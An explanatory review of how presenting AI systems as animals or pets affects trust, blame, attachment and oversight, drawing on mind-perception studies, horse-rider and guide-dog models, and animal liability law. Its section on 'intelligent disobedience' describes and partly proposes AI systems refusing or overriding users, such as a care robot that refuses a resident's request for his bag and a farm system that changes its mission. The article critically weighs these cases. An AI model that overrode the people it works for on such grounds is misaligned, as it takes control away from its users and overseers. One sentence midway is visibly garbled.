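# Animal and pet framings of AI systems and their effect on user trust and oversight

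## What it means to present a machine as an animal

An animal framing presents a machine as an animal, a pet or some other creature. Examples include Jennie, a robot puppy that Tombot designed as a companion; the bird mascot of the language-learning app Duolingo; and Wysa, a mental-health chatbot depicted as a cartoon penguin. The same system could instead be framed as a person or a tool. The choice may affect how much people trust a machine, whom they blame when it fails, how attached to it they become, and whether they will overrule it or switch it off. Few experiments have compared an animal framing with a human or tool framing of the same system. More have used a zoomorphic machine, one that looks or behaves like an animal, without comparing it to another version.

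In *Great Chain of Agents*, Jung, Qiu and colleagues (2022) gave online workers a text chatbot that introduced itself as a trained professional, a dog, a book or something else, depending on the group. The workers had to classify or look up birds. Suppose the chatbot suggests that a bird has a hooked beak, but the worker thinks it is straight. The worker might defer to the professional because of its supposed training, but check the dog's suggestion and forgive it for being wrong. Forgiveness wouldn't apply to the book, and closing its window would be easy, whereas closing the dog's might feel slightly unkind. These are guesses, but they concern separate outcomes (deference, checking, blame and willingness to stop), and one question about trust would not capture them all.

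### The channels of a framing

A framing can reach the user through words and names, through looks, through behaviour, and through the role it gives the user.

Of words, looks and behaviour, words are the easiest to isolate. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, changed only a written description, so that participants read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. To test looks, Matsui and Koike (2021), in *Who Is to Blame?*, kept the same synthetic voice and script and varied the figure on the screen, which was human-like, robot-like, dog-like, angel-like or missing. Their study directly compares an animal framing with human and robot ones. Behaviour, which includes whimpering, wagging a tail and following someone round the room, may affect people differently than looks do. *Edible agents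 with perceptible minds* (2026) cites one robot experiment in which human-like looks raised people's sense that the machine could feel, and another in which behaviour affected how far they thought it could plan and control itself.

The user's role gets less attention. An interface can present the user as an owner who looks after a pet, a handler who directs a trained animal and is responsible for it, or an operator who runs equipment. Roles like these matter to robot ethicist Kate Darling's case for comparing robots with animals rather than people.

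Studies that change several channels at once are hard to interpret. Jung and colleagues varied the picture, the greeting and the backstory together. Their dog opened with "Woof woof" and claimed to be "super good at finding stuff". If workers had trusted it more than the professional, the reason might have been the picture or the boast, and a book with the same boast might have done just as well. Separating these effects would require mixing the channels, for example by pairing the dog's picture with the professional's script. Testing every combination of four channels with two settings each would take sixteen versions. A bundled comparison is still useful to a company choosing a mascot, which may only want to know whether the whole dog package beats the whole professional package, but it can't show which part of the package to keep.

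### Trust, reliance and the other outcomes

Trust is a person's belief that a system will do what is needed, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the act of following the system's advice or leaving it to act. Calibration is the match between how far people trust or rely on a system and how reliable it is.

Users' trust in a system can differ greatly from their reliance on it. In a hypothetical case, a system gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and two users both rate their trust in it at 5 out of 7.

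| Invented example | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 95 | 60 |
| Wrong ones among those followed | 17 | 5 |
| Recommendations rejected | 5 | 40 |
| Right ones among those rejected | 2 | 25 |

User B catches 15 of the 20 errors and user A catches only 3, but B also rejects 25 good recommendations. If a correct decision means following good advice or rejecting bad advice, A makes 81 correct decisions and B makes 70. B follows 12 fewer bad recommendations than A but rejects 23 more good ones, so B is the better overseer only if following a bad recommendation does at least 1.9 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is plausible for drug doses but much less so for film suggestions.

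Following the right share of recommendations also doesn't show that a user relies on the system well. A user who followed 80 recommendations picked at random would look perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the advice is right, but would make 68 correct decisions on average, fewer than A or B. The result depends on which recommendations the user rejects, and a trust score doesn't measure that. An animal framing could therefore raise questionnaire trust without changing any decisions, and it could also change many decisions with no effect on the questionnaire results.

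Deference means following a system's advice or request against one's own judgement, so a study can observe it only where the two conflict. Override means rejecting, correcting or stopping what a system is doing. Oversight means watching a system and being ready and able to override it or shut it down. Blame is how people divide responsibility between the machine, its user and its maker after something goes wrong. Attachment is a lasting emotional bond, shown by seeking closeness and by distress at loss, though many studies use the word for something weaker.

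### Agency and experience

Research on mind perception, the mental capacities people attribute to other beings, offers a way to predict which of these outcomes an animal framing should affect. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) analysed 2,399 completed online surveys. Each respondent compared every pair of 13 characters on one capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, for a total of 78 comparisons. The characters included Charlie, a springer spaniel described as a "beloved member" of his family, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with gaze, facial expressions and babble. An accountant and an advertising worker represented adults in general.

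Ratings of the 18 capacities varied along two dimensions. The first was experience, the perceived capacity to feel, which included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. It accounted for 88% of the variance. The second was agency, the perceived capacity to plan, choose and control oneself, which included self-control, morality, memory and planning. It accounted for another 8%.

Normal adults ranked highest on both experience and agency, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007). Respondents rated animals such as the dog high on experience and low on agency. They gave the robot Kismet almost no experience, roughly as much as a dead woman, and a moderate amount of agency, which Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, place between that of a chimpanzee and that of a five-year-old girl. Kismet scored far below the living characters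 on experience, all of which reached at least the midpoint of the scale, according to a 2017 post on the economics site Econlib. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026) offers one explanation, that people expect machines to plan and compute but see them as inherently unable to feel.

The same respondents also judged which of two characters deserved more punishment for causing a death, and which would be more painful to harm. Judgements about punishment correlated much more with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22), while the reverse was true of judgements about harm (0.26 for agency and 0.85 for experience). Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, give the example of a puppy, which people protect from harm but do not blame for injustice. They also describe moral typecasting, a tendency to see others either as agents who do right or wrong or as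 patients to whom it is done. If typecasting extends to machines, making a robot look vulnerable could by itself make it look less responsible.

### What an animal framing should do

If presenting a machine as an animal moves it from the robot Kismet's position in the 2007 survey towards the dog Charlie's, people should see more feeling in it and less planning. They should then be more reluctant to hurt it and less inclined to blame it. The survey asked about punishment but not advice, so the prediction about authority also assumes that people give more weight to advice from something they think can plan and judge. If they do, an animal framing should reduce deference, which would help oversight, but raise concern for the machine, which could make people hesitate to stop it when they need to.

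The effect of an animal framing depends on what it replaces. Presenting a machine as a dog rather than a human should reduce the blame and authority people assign to it, but there is no reason to expect more concern, since adults score highest on experience too. Ladak and colleagues describe a survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and others in which human-like robots drew more moral concern than animal-like ones. Presenting the machine as a dog rather than a book, which neither feels nor plans, should attract more concern and, if anything, more blame. The animal framing should both raise concern and lower blame and authority only when the alternative is a machine that people already see as a planner without feelings.

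The effect of an animal framing is harder to predict for switching a machine off than for hurting it. In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (2025), the more agency people saw in a target, the more they judged killing it to be worse than torturing it, and the more experience they saw, the more they judged torture to be worse. If people think of shutdown as killing, an animal framing might protect a robot from being kicked but do little to stop people from switching it off. However, Kurt Gray told the Harvard Gazette that seeing feelings in a man in a persistent vegetative state makes it feel wrong to pull the plug, which suggests that an animal framing could discourage shutdown too. The 2007 data don't settle the question, because the wish to save a character from destruction rose with both agency and experience.

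The two-dimension model has critics. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, argue that Gray's method shows how people tell beings apart and says little about how they divide up mental life itself. In their own studies each participant rated a being, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities, and three clusters emerged: body (hunger, pain, tiredness), heart (embarrassment, pride, guilt) and mind (remembering, seeing, working toward a goal). I don't count — the basic prediction survives this, because

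ecause Weisman and colleagues reproduced Gray's result when they had people compare beings, and an animal framing invites that kind of comparison. Their clusters do suggest that "experience" is too coarse a label. Telling right from wrong and exercising self-restraint belonged with guilt and pride in the heart cluster. A robot dog that whimpers may therefore draw sympathy alone, while one that looks guilty beside a broken vase might draw some blame as well.

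The agency people attribute to machines also differs between countries. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, put Gray's questions to 500 people in Japan, who rated robots and supercomputers above adult humans on agency. Presenting a machine as an animal could therefore reduce its perceived agency more in Japan than in countries where machines are rated lower.

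### Perceived mind across real AI systems

The 2007 survey included one robot. Ladak and colleagues asked 975 US adults about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Each participant saw the name, a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems' perceived agency ranged from 21.85 for Jennie, the robot puppy, to 39.42 for Cicero, Meta's program for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. Their perceived experience was lower, from 4.86 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 16.87 for Jennie.

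Three of the 14 systems are animal-shaped, and participants rated them differently. Jennie fits the prediction well, with the most experience, the least agency and the highest score for moral patiency (35.92), which combined how wrong it would be to harm the system with how much moral concern it deserves. Participants still credited an ant with far more feeling. Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged industrial robot, had more agency than Jennie and no more experience than most of the other machines. Wysa, the penguin chatbot, scored much like ChatGPT on both dimensions of mind, yet ranked near the top for moral agency despite its animal form. Moral agency combined how wrong it would be for the system to harm someone with how far it would deserve to be held responsible. Only Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored significantly higher than Wysa on this measure. Ladak and colleagues suggest that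 the harm a mental-health chatbot could do may explain Wysa's score.

The survey compared different products rather than one product under different framings, so it cannot show how Wysa would have scored without the penguin. It does reveal a weakness in the prediction about blame. Across the 14 systems, each extra point of perceived agency was associated with 0.28 more points of moral agency and 0.20 more of moral patiency. Each extra point of perceived experience was associated with 0.26 more points of moral agency and 0.43 more of moral patiency. If these associations are causal, which the survey cannot establish, an animal framing that added 10 points of experience and removed 10 of agency would raise moral patiency by 2.3 points and lower moral agency by only 0.2. People would then care somewhat more about the machine and hold it about as responsible as before.

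The experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, with 2,702 participants, come closer to a causal test because they varied how an AI was described, though none of the reported descriptions presented it as an animal. Calling the AI sentient raised perceived mind and moral consideration more than calling it autonomous did, while calling it autonomous raised perceived threat more. Calling it sentient also made it seem more autonomous, and this effect was larger than the reverse. If an animal framing works the same way, people who attribute more feeling to an AI because of it could also attribute some more agency, and the expected drop in blame and authority would shrink or disappear.

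## Working animals as a model for supervising machines

Surveys of perceived mind record first impressions, often of machines the respondents have never used. The case for comparing machines with animals draws instead on the experience of farmers, riders and dog handlers, who get useful work from animals they cannot question or fully control.

A designer can use ideas from horse riding to decide how a car should hand back the steering, without mentioning horses to the driver. A company can also use an animal framing by telling drivers to think of the car as a horse, in the hope that they will supervise it better. The main experiments from this work tested designs borrowed from riding and didn't compare an animal framing with a human or tool framing of the same machine.

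### Darling's case for the comparison

In *The New Breed* (2021), Kate Darling makes the general case for comparing robots with animals. She argues that people compare robots with humans almost automatically, and that this misleads them because artificial intelligence works so differently from human intelligence. She told Kozlov in the interview *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots* that animals are also autonomous things that can sense, make decisions and learn, and that people have dealt with them before. People used oxen to plough, pigeons to carry mail and dolphins to find mines because each animal could do something they couldn't. In Freethink's *Meet MIT’s Kate Darling*, she describes the horse-drawn carriage as, in some ways, the original semi-autonomous vehicle.

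Darling expects the comparison with animals to change how people react to robots. People who expect a robot to behave like a human end up disappointed, and those who see robots as substitute humans worry about being replaced. People don't worry that a dog will replace its owner's friends. She would like companies to build machines that work with people as an ox works with a farmer. The farmer stays responsible for what the pair does, much as a dog's owner may be liable for a bite. Darling sees the danger as "humans exploiting humans", for example when companies use likeable robots to manipulate their customers.

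Darling's examples show that people have long worked with autonomous creatures, but not that they supervised them well. The examples are also a favourable sample, since humans chose the species that suited them and bred many of them for the work over thousands of years. Darling herself mentions a problem for oversight: soldiers sometimes made bad decisions because they wanted to save a dog or a horse. She sees the same risk with bomb-disposal robots, although she thinks the comfort soldiers get from such bonds may outweigh it.

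### The evidence on trust in animals

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, used the same comparison a decade earlier. The aim in military robotics was to turn robots from tools into teammates that need less supervision. In *Human-Animal Teams As An Analog For Future Human-Robot Teams*, Phillips, Ososky and colleagues (2012) proposed human-animal teams as a metaphor for what such robots would be able to do, and described a range of animal-team capabilities that could guide their design.

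*Human-Animal Trust as an Analog for Human-Robot Trust* (Billings, Schaefer and colleagues, 2012) is a review of the evidence written for the US Army Research Laboratory. The searches returned 166 articles, most of them irrelevant. The final set of 22 sources included 12 empirical or qualitative studies and 10 theoretical works. Most concerned pets or horses and their riders, and many measured trust only in passing. Two compared a live dog with a robotic one.

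The reviewers identified factors that seem to affect trust in an animal. Some belong to the person, such as experience and training, and some to the animal, such as predictability and performance. Others include communication and risk. Nearly all of these factors also appear in the team's earlier work on trust in robots, which is their main reason for thinking the comparison is apt.

The overlap is weaker support than it looks, because predictability and performance would also matter for trust in a babysitter or a bridge. The robot research had also identified failure rates, false alarms and transparency, which bear more directly on calibration, but the animal studies had examined none of them. Billings and colleagues filled the gap with conjecture, suggesting, for example, that a robot's failures correspond to the times when an animal falls back on instinct. They also acknowledged that most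 work on how people come to trust animals was theoretical or anecdotal. Four years later, in *The Application And Extension Of The Human-Animal Team Model*, Kapalo, Phillips and Fiore (2016) were still suggesting ways to test the model empirically.

### Does familiarity with animals calibrate trust?

Lum (2023), in *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming*, argues that people are better at recognising the limits of animals than those of robots because most have far more experience with animals. According to the paper, if a robot's design draws on human-animal relationships, people will apply what they know about animals to it. Their expectations and trust will then roughly match what the robot can do, and they will get less frustrated when it falls short. Lum cites the 2012 paper by Phillips and colleagues for the claim about recognising limits and adds no data of her own.

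People plausibly know animals better than robots, though this is less plausible for chatbots, which many people now use every day. But someone who has owned a spaniel may not know how often a search dog misses its target. Even people who work with an animal every day cannot fully predict its behavior. Billings and colleagues cite Tilikum, a killer whale that killed its trainer during a Sea World show in 2010. They also report that people keep some mistrust of even well-trained animals, because a horse, for example, may always bolt. That wariness is probably the most useful attitude a machine's supervisor could learn from riders. But riders are wary because they know what horses do, so a machine shaped like a horse might not make people without that knowledge wary.

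The same review cites research in which people inferred abilities from appearance, whether or not the inference was correct. So people may well apply their beliefs about animals to an animal-like robot, including beliefs that are false of the robot.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that robots and animals have similar limits. *See Spot Guide* (2024), which compared guide dogs with the Boston Dynamics robot Spot, noted that the kinds of distractions that affect a dog are no problem for the robot. Suppose a robot searches 100 rooms and makes mistakes in 20 of them, all rooms with mirrors. Its handler, thinking of dogs, expects mistakes in the 20 rooms where someone has left food. The handler correctly expects the robot to get 80 rooms right. But if food and mirrors are unrelated, rechecking the rooms with food will catch only 4 of the 20 mistakes on average, the same as rechecking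 20 rooms at random.

Lower frustration with a machine's mistakes isn't clearly good for oversight. A user who forgives a mistake will keep using the machine, which is sensible if it is mostly reliable, but may stop correcting or reporting its errors. Billings and colleagues suggest that people forgive human errors, and perhaps animal errors, more readily than machine errors. They also mention Roomba owners who didn't expect perfection and tidied the room beforehand to help the machine. If an animal framing only lowers expectations, it will improve the calibration of trust only among people who trusted the machine too much to begin with.

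A direct test would give two groups the same imperfect robot, describe it to one group as a search dog and to the other as search equipment, and count how often each group overrules it when it is right and when it is wrong. Neither Lum nor the Army review reports such a test.

### How animal teams differ from machine teams

*Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* (Cohen, Grimm and colleagues, 2025) is a conceptual paper, with no experiment, about teams of a person, an animal and a machine. Its airport security example illustrates a difference that matters for trust. Dog handlers often work only with particular dogs because they need to know how reliable the individual animal is, while X-ray operators rotate between machines and have the same general expectations of each.

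An AI model is more like the X-ray machine in this respect. Copies of the same version behave much alike, so a fault that one user discovers is relevant to all the others. A user who thinks of a chatbot as "my dog" might attribute an error to its individual character and miss what people have learned from other copies. This is speculative, but researchers could easily test it by warning users about another copy's mistakes and seeing whether they act on the warning.

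Cohen and colleagues also note that relationships with animals are more social and emotional than those with robots, a difference they attribute to evolutionary history. They add that reliability may mean doing the task without breaking for a machine, but sticking to its training and obeying commands for an animal. Some guide dogs become more prone to pulling over time, and their handlers learn to expect and counter it.

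### The horse and the rider

The horse-and-rider model grew out of problems in airliner cockpits. Automation had reduced pilots' physical work, but it left them supervising a system they no longer felt through the controls, and they sometimes had to ask what it was doing. The NASA paper *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams et al., 2003) compares a cyclist and a mounted policeman in a crowded park. The cyclist has to stop to read a map, while the policeman can look around as the horse avoids trees and people, and can feel through the saddle and reins where the horse is going.

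A horse on a loose rein chooses its path while the rider attends to something else, still feeling the movement and correcting it now and then. A rider using a tight rein directs the horse closely. These may be the two ends of a continuum of control. To reproduce this in a vehicle, the designers give the driver a stick that the automation can also move. The driver feels the automation's planned movements through the stick and can take more control by gripping it more firmly. If the automation cannot reliably determine the way, it drives more cautiously and tries to re-engage the driver. If the driver is incapacitated, it brings the vehicle to a safe state.

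Overriding such a vehicle requires no special action because the driver uses the control already in hand, and this is the model's most useful idea for oversight. A pilot using an ordinary autopilot may have to notice that something is wrong and work out which of several systems is flying the aircraft before intervening.

Flemisch and colleagues don't want designers to copy everything about horses. Riders have to stay alert even on routine rides, and they need substantial training. A horse also assesses its rider and may not follow one who seems inexperienced, particularly when the risk is high. A car that behaved this way would resist novice drivers in dangerous situations, when they most needed to stop it.

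### Simulator tests of the loose rein

In *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) tested the idea with ten people in a driving simulator at the German Aerospace Center. They drove a winding 3.5 km road using a stick that could push back. Each participant tried manual control, a tight rein with slight assistance, a loose rein on which the automation did most of the steering, and full automation, which let them take their hands off the stick. In some runs they also did a visual search task on a second screen.

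Full automation freed the most attention, with participants completing an average of 35.2 search tasks, compared with 6.6 under manual control. At the end of the last run, the automation failed in a bend and sounded a warning. All five drivers under full automation left the road, while all five on the loose rein stayed on it, though some strayed briefly into the opposite lane.

The sample was only ten people, and the researchers called the data preliminary. But if the type of automation made no difference and they had assigned drivers to it at random, a split this complete would occur by chance only once in 126 times. The participants had rated full automation highly before the failure, so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference that mattered most for safety.

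NASA also developed an aircraft version, and *Piloted Evaluation of the H-Mode, a Variable Autonomy Control System* traces it to the metaphor of a "well-trained horse". Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, in *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, evaluated a related control with 24 pilots in a desktop simulator. The automation moved the stick as it flew each straight segment, then released control. The pilot had to steer onto the next segment and pull a trigger to re-engage the automation. Under full automation, the pilot only monitored the flight. In one run, the researchers switched the automation off without an alert. Pilots with the shared control noticed after 26.4 seconds on average, and those under full automation after 117 seconds.

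The shared control differed from full automation in two ways, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Its pilots could feel the stick move, but they also had to act at every turn, and the failure prevented them from re-engaging the automation after a turn. They may have noticed the failure sooner because they tried to use something that no longer worked. If so, regular involvement is what helps, and a software agent that asks its user for direction at each stage might have a similar effect without physical feedback. Many of the study's other comparisons, including an objective test of the pilots' awareness of the flight, showed no significant difference between shared control and full automation.

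Driving research unrelated to horses also supports keeping people's hands on the controls. *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022) cites an earlier finding that shared steering can be much safer than full automation when the automation fails silently. The case for shared control therefore doesn't depend on horses, however useful they were as inspiration. Neither simulator study presented the vehicle as an animal, so they can't show whether telling drivers to think of a horse would have helped.

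### The guide dog that refuses

A guide dog's handler has to accept that the dog will sometimes refuse a command, whereas a rider on a loose rein still expects the horse to go where it is told. Trainers deliberately teach guide dogs to stay where they are if the handler says "forward" when a car is coming, a behaviour called intelligent disobedience. The handler can then investigate why the dog has stopped. This works because the dog has noticed something the handler hasn't, and because avoiding the car is good for both of them.

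Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems should have the same ability. She uses a five-step model that she developed with Peter Stone. A robot guiding a blind person to a shop would go through it as follows:

1. Global objectives: the robot has a standing goal of keeping the person safe.
2. Local objectives: it works out what the person wants now, which is to reach the shop.
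3. Plan recognition: it infers how the person means to get there, for example by taking the next left turn.
4. Consistency check: it compares the plan with both goals and finds that the turn is safe but leads to a crossing that the person can't manage.
5. Mediation: it suggests another route, asks for clarification or, if necessary, refuses.

A robot that did all this would look further ahead than a dog that stops at the kerb. Mirsky also applies the idea to other machines, with a different form of disobedience for each level of autonomy.

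| Level of autonomy | Mirsky's example of disobedience |
|---|---|
| L0, none | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor, which only looks like disobedience |
| L1, support | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction |
| L2, occasional | A robot vacuum refuses to go on cleaning because a small animal is in its path |
| L3, limited | A surgical robot pauses a human operator's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
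| L4, full within constraints | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted safety zone in an emergency |
| L5, full | A farm-management system switches to a crop outside its original mission |

Mirsky classifies a guide dog's refusal to cross as L2 and its pulling the handler away from an obstacle as L3. She also classifies efforts to make ChatGPT less sycophantic as L2, because a less sycophantic model disregards the user's implicit wish for agreement.

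The guide dog comparison supports some of these examples much better than others. When a guide dog refuses to move, the handler loses a few seconds and can still decide what to do. The warehouse robot and the farm system take new actions that may be hard to reverse, and a guide dog's record is no evidence that letting them do so would be safe. Even the grammar checker goes too far, since a lawyer may have dismissed the correction because the odd wording was intentional, and Mirsky's own description of L1 leaves that decision to the user.

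A machine may also act toward a different outcome from the one the user wants. In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), which applies the five steps to a care home, a resident called Mohammed asks a robot to fetch his bag. The robot infers from what he says that he wants to relax with a cigarette and that the bag may contain some, so it overrides the request. A blind person about to step in front of a car would almost certainly welcome a guide dog's refusal if they could see the car. But Mohammed presumably knows what is in his bag, so the robot isn't acting on information he lacks, and its refusal needs a separate justification, such as the home's rules or the risk to other residents.

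### Who gets the last word

Mirsky sets limits on the proposal. Research should start with cases where the machine and its human teammates fully share their objectives, the machine should have clearly defined boundaries, and its human designers should keep ultimate control, for instance over the thresholds at which it acts. But the designers' control over thresholds does not help a user waiting at the kerb when a robot guide wrongly refuses to cross an empty road. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) adds a requirement for a chain of command through which the user can override the machine's objection and make it carry out the order. This would help the user at the kerb, but it would also let a user who is wrong overrule the machine.

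The importance of that override depends on how often the machine refuses without good reason. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the problem as a game between a leader who gives commands and a follower who knows more about the hazards. In the model, the follower can disobey and still get the pair to their goal whenever a safe path exists, and can prevent harm when none does. But the paper also notes that real surroundings change and AI systems make mistakes.

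Even if a robot is fairly accurate, most of its refusals could be mistakes. Suppose a user gives 1,000 commands to go forward, of which 10 are dangerous. The robot refuses 9 of the dangerous commands and mistakenly refuses 30 of the 990 safe ones. It responds correctly to about 97% of all commands, but fewer than a quarter of its refusals are justified. A user who notices this may start overriding every refusal, including the 9 that would have kept them out of danger. Users therefore need some way to tell justified refusals from mistakes.

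Mirsky recognises that disobedience that goes against the user's intuition can reduce trust, even when it turns out well. Drawing on other research, she recommends letting users request explanations. She also warns that people could exploit a system's capacity to disobey by persuading it to set aside its own safeguards.

If an animal framing makes a machine seem to have less agency, people may give its objections less weight. But Mirsky suggests that a machine that refuses a command in order to prevent harm may seem to have higher status than one that always complies. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger in a robot guide dog. An experiment could compare how people respond to the same refusals from a dog-like and a box-like guide.

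### Machines that talk

Lum bases the comparison partly on the premise that neither animals nor robots can give people information in natural language. Current AI systems can, including some that control robots, which makes them unlike animals in more than one way. Dog owners know that a dog can get distracted, but their experience doesn't prepare them for a chatbot that invents references. A dog also can't argue when its handler overrules it, whereas a chatbot may well persuade its user to accept a wrong decision.

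The best reply is that language fixes one of the main problems with animal teammates. A guide dog can't explain in detail why it has stopped, and Cohen and colleagues suggest pairing the dog with a camera and a vision system that would tell the handler. Mirsky's mediation step also works much better if the machine can describe the danger and propose an alternative. A machine that talks could be easier to supervise than a dog if its explanations are accurate and the user can check at least some of them. The objection applies less to the horse-and-rider model, which relies mainly on touch.

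Darling's argument suggests another reply, that a reminder that a machine's abilities differ from a person's might be most valuable for a chatbot, because fluent speech is one of the things that tempt people to treat a machine as human. This seems right, but it abandons most of Lum's claim, since users would rely on a general warning against expecting human abilities rather than on detailed knowledge of what animals can't do. Telling users that the system makes mistakes a person wouldn't might work as well as comparing it to a dog.

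### Months with one animal

Handlers get their knowledge from working with a particular animal, not from a general idea of dogs. Training people and animals can take months or years, and sniffer dogs and their handlers train as a pair. Similarly, Billings and colleagues write that riders need to spend time with a horse every day to learn how it will react. Someone opening a chatbot for the first time has had no such preparation, so an animal framing could make them as confident as a handler without the knowledge to justify it.

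A defender of the comparison can reply that some work with animals is quicker to learn. According to Flemisch and colleagues, many people who drive horse carts for practical purposes reach an acceptable level through informal instruction and trial and error. The pilots who tested NASA's shared control spent only 12 hours in the study over two days, including their training. Copies of a model also behave much alike, so a developer could collect the model's typical mistakes and let every new user practise on them, which no dog trainer can do for every handler.

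Trial and error works only when people can see the errors. A driver notices immediately when a cart goes into a ditch, but a patient may never find out that a chatbot's confident answer about a drug dose was wrong. An update can also change a model's behaviour overnight. A handler expects to train with a new dog before relying on it in traffic, and users who applied the comparison would likewise test a model after a major update before relying on it.

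## Who is blamed when an animal-like machine does harm

People who keep animals are usually responsible for the harm the animals do, and some writers on robot law think robot owners should be responsible for their robots too. Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu (2009), in *Robots as Animals*, argued that owners of semi-autonomous machines should be liable for supervising them negligently, as owners of domesticated animals are. Danaher (2019), in *Are robots like animals?*, explains the appeal of this idea with the example of a horse that bolts through a farmers' market. Even the best trainer can't control a horse at all times, but the owner may still have to pay for the damage. By the same reasoning, a robot's owner couldn't escape liability just because the robot acted on its own.

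Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues (2010), in *Liability in Robotics*, revised the proposal by separating dangerous robots from safe ones. They suggested, by analogy with dangerous dogs, that bans or restrictions might be appropriate for dangerous robots. Such rules may suit robots better than dogs, since two dogs of the same breed can differ much more in temperament than two copies of the same robot.

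Both papers are about what the law should be. There is much less evidence on whether presenting a robot as an animal changes whom people blame.

### What the owner knew

Strict liability is legal responsibility for harm without proof of intent or carelessness. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (Henderson, 2026) gives dynamite users, lion tamers and makers of faulty chainsaws as examples of people who face it. In a negligence claim, by contrast, the injured person has to show that the other party failed to take reasonable care.

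The common law traditionally holds the keeper of a dangerous wild animal strictly liable, however careful the keeper was. With a domestic animal, strict liability depends on whether the owner knew, or should have known, about its "vicious propensities". The New York Court of Appeals applied this rule in *Flanders v Goodfellow* (2025). A dog had slipped past one of its owners and bitten a postal worker's shoulder as she handed him a package. He testified that he had never seen the dog growl or bare its teeth. Two other postal workers described it snarling and slamming into the windows during deliveries, so loudly that anyone at home would have noticed. The court decided that their evidence was enough for a trial on whether the owners should have known.

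The word "vicious" is misleading here because it covers any tendency to endanger others. An injured person also doesn't have to prove that the dog had bitten anyone before.

In the same case, the court allowed negligence claims against owners of domestic animals, which New York had barred since 2006. Under the old rule, an owner who had no reason to know of an animal's dangerous tendency paid nothing, even if the owner had been careless. The judges objected that this gave owners little reason to learn about their animals' behaviour. An injured person can now claim under strict liability, negligence or both.

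### A robot dog knocks down a visitor

Suppose a 30 kg household robot dog runs to the front door to greet a visitor and knocks her over. She breaks her wrist, which costs her $20,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

Under product liability, she would claim against the maker and have to prove that the robot was defective. A failed sensor would probably count. If every part worked as intended, she could argue that the maker should have warned buyers or that the design was unsafe, perhaps because a lower speed limit near people would have prevented the fall at little cost. Henderson recognises that a defect may seem impossible to prove in a neural network of billions of inscrutable numbers, but argues that existing law will work far better than its critics suggest. In the European Union, a new directive makes clear that software and AI count as products. Member states have until 9 December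 2026 to implement it, according to *Legal Framework for AI Agent Liability Remains Undefined*.

Under negligence, she could sue the owner for letting the robot roam when guests were due. The American judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the size of that harm. If the robot knocks over one visitor in 1,000 and each fall costs $20,000, the expected harm is $20 a visit. Shutting the robot in another room takes a minute, so an owner who knows the risk and doesn't do so is probably negligent. She could also sue the maker for negligence if it had tested the robot carelessly.

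Under the rule for domestic animals, the owner would be strictly liable only if there had been a warning, such as an earlier fall. Under the rule for dangerous animals, the owner would be liable even without one. For that rule to apply, a lawmaker would first have to classify the robot as dangerous, which would be hard to justify for most household machines.

| Who pays the visitor? | Careful owner, no earlier falls, no defect | Owner saw it knock over a child and did nothing | Careful owner, no earlier falls, faulty sensor |
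|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Nobody | The maker, if she proves a defect | The maker |
| Negligence | Nobody | The owner | The maker, if it was careless |
| Domestic-animal rule | Nobody | The owner | Nobody |
| Dangerous-animal rule | The owner | The owner | The owner |

The maker never pays under either animal rule. If a legislature added an animal rule to product liability, the visitor would have a second person to claim from, and an owner who paid damages for harm caused by a faulty sensor might recover the money from the maker. But if the animal rule replaced product liability, customers would pay for bad design. The 2009 proposal is therefore much more attractive as an addition to existing law than as a substitute for it.

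Without new legislation, courts might also refuse to extend an animal rule to machines. In *Is a Person Liable for Damages Caused by His Roomba Vacuum Cleaner?*, Finkel considers a similar question in Jewish law. A man demonstrates his robot vacuum at a neighbour's house, and it sucks up a child's gold earring. Finkel answers that the rules on damage by animals don't apply, because the medieval authority Maimonides limited them to living creatures.

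### Who has the warning signs

A dog's owner usually knows the dog better than anyone else, so it makes sense for liability to depend on what the owner knew. With robots, the maker often knows more. Suppose a company sells 50,000 robot dogs, 100 of them each knock someone over in the first year, and each robot reports the accident to the company. The other 49,900 owners have seen nothing wrong. Under the domestic-animal rule, most of those owners would pay nothing for a first accident, and the rule wouldn't apply to the company.

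In New York's 2006 decision, a breeding bull had attacked a carpenter in a dairy barn. He argued that the farmer should have restrained the bull or warned him about it, because breeding bulls are generally dangerous. The court refused to infer from the kind of animal that its owner knew it was dangerous. That reasoning makes little sense for copies of the same robot, which tend to share their faults. A sensible animal rule for robots would treat an accident involving one copy as a warning about the others, and would require the maker to pass that warning on to owners.

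Liability based on knowledge could also discourage oversight, because an owner who turned off accident notifications could claim ignorance. The "should have known" part of the rule limits this defense, but only if courts expect owners to read the notifications.

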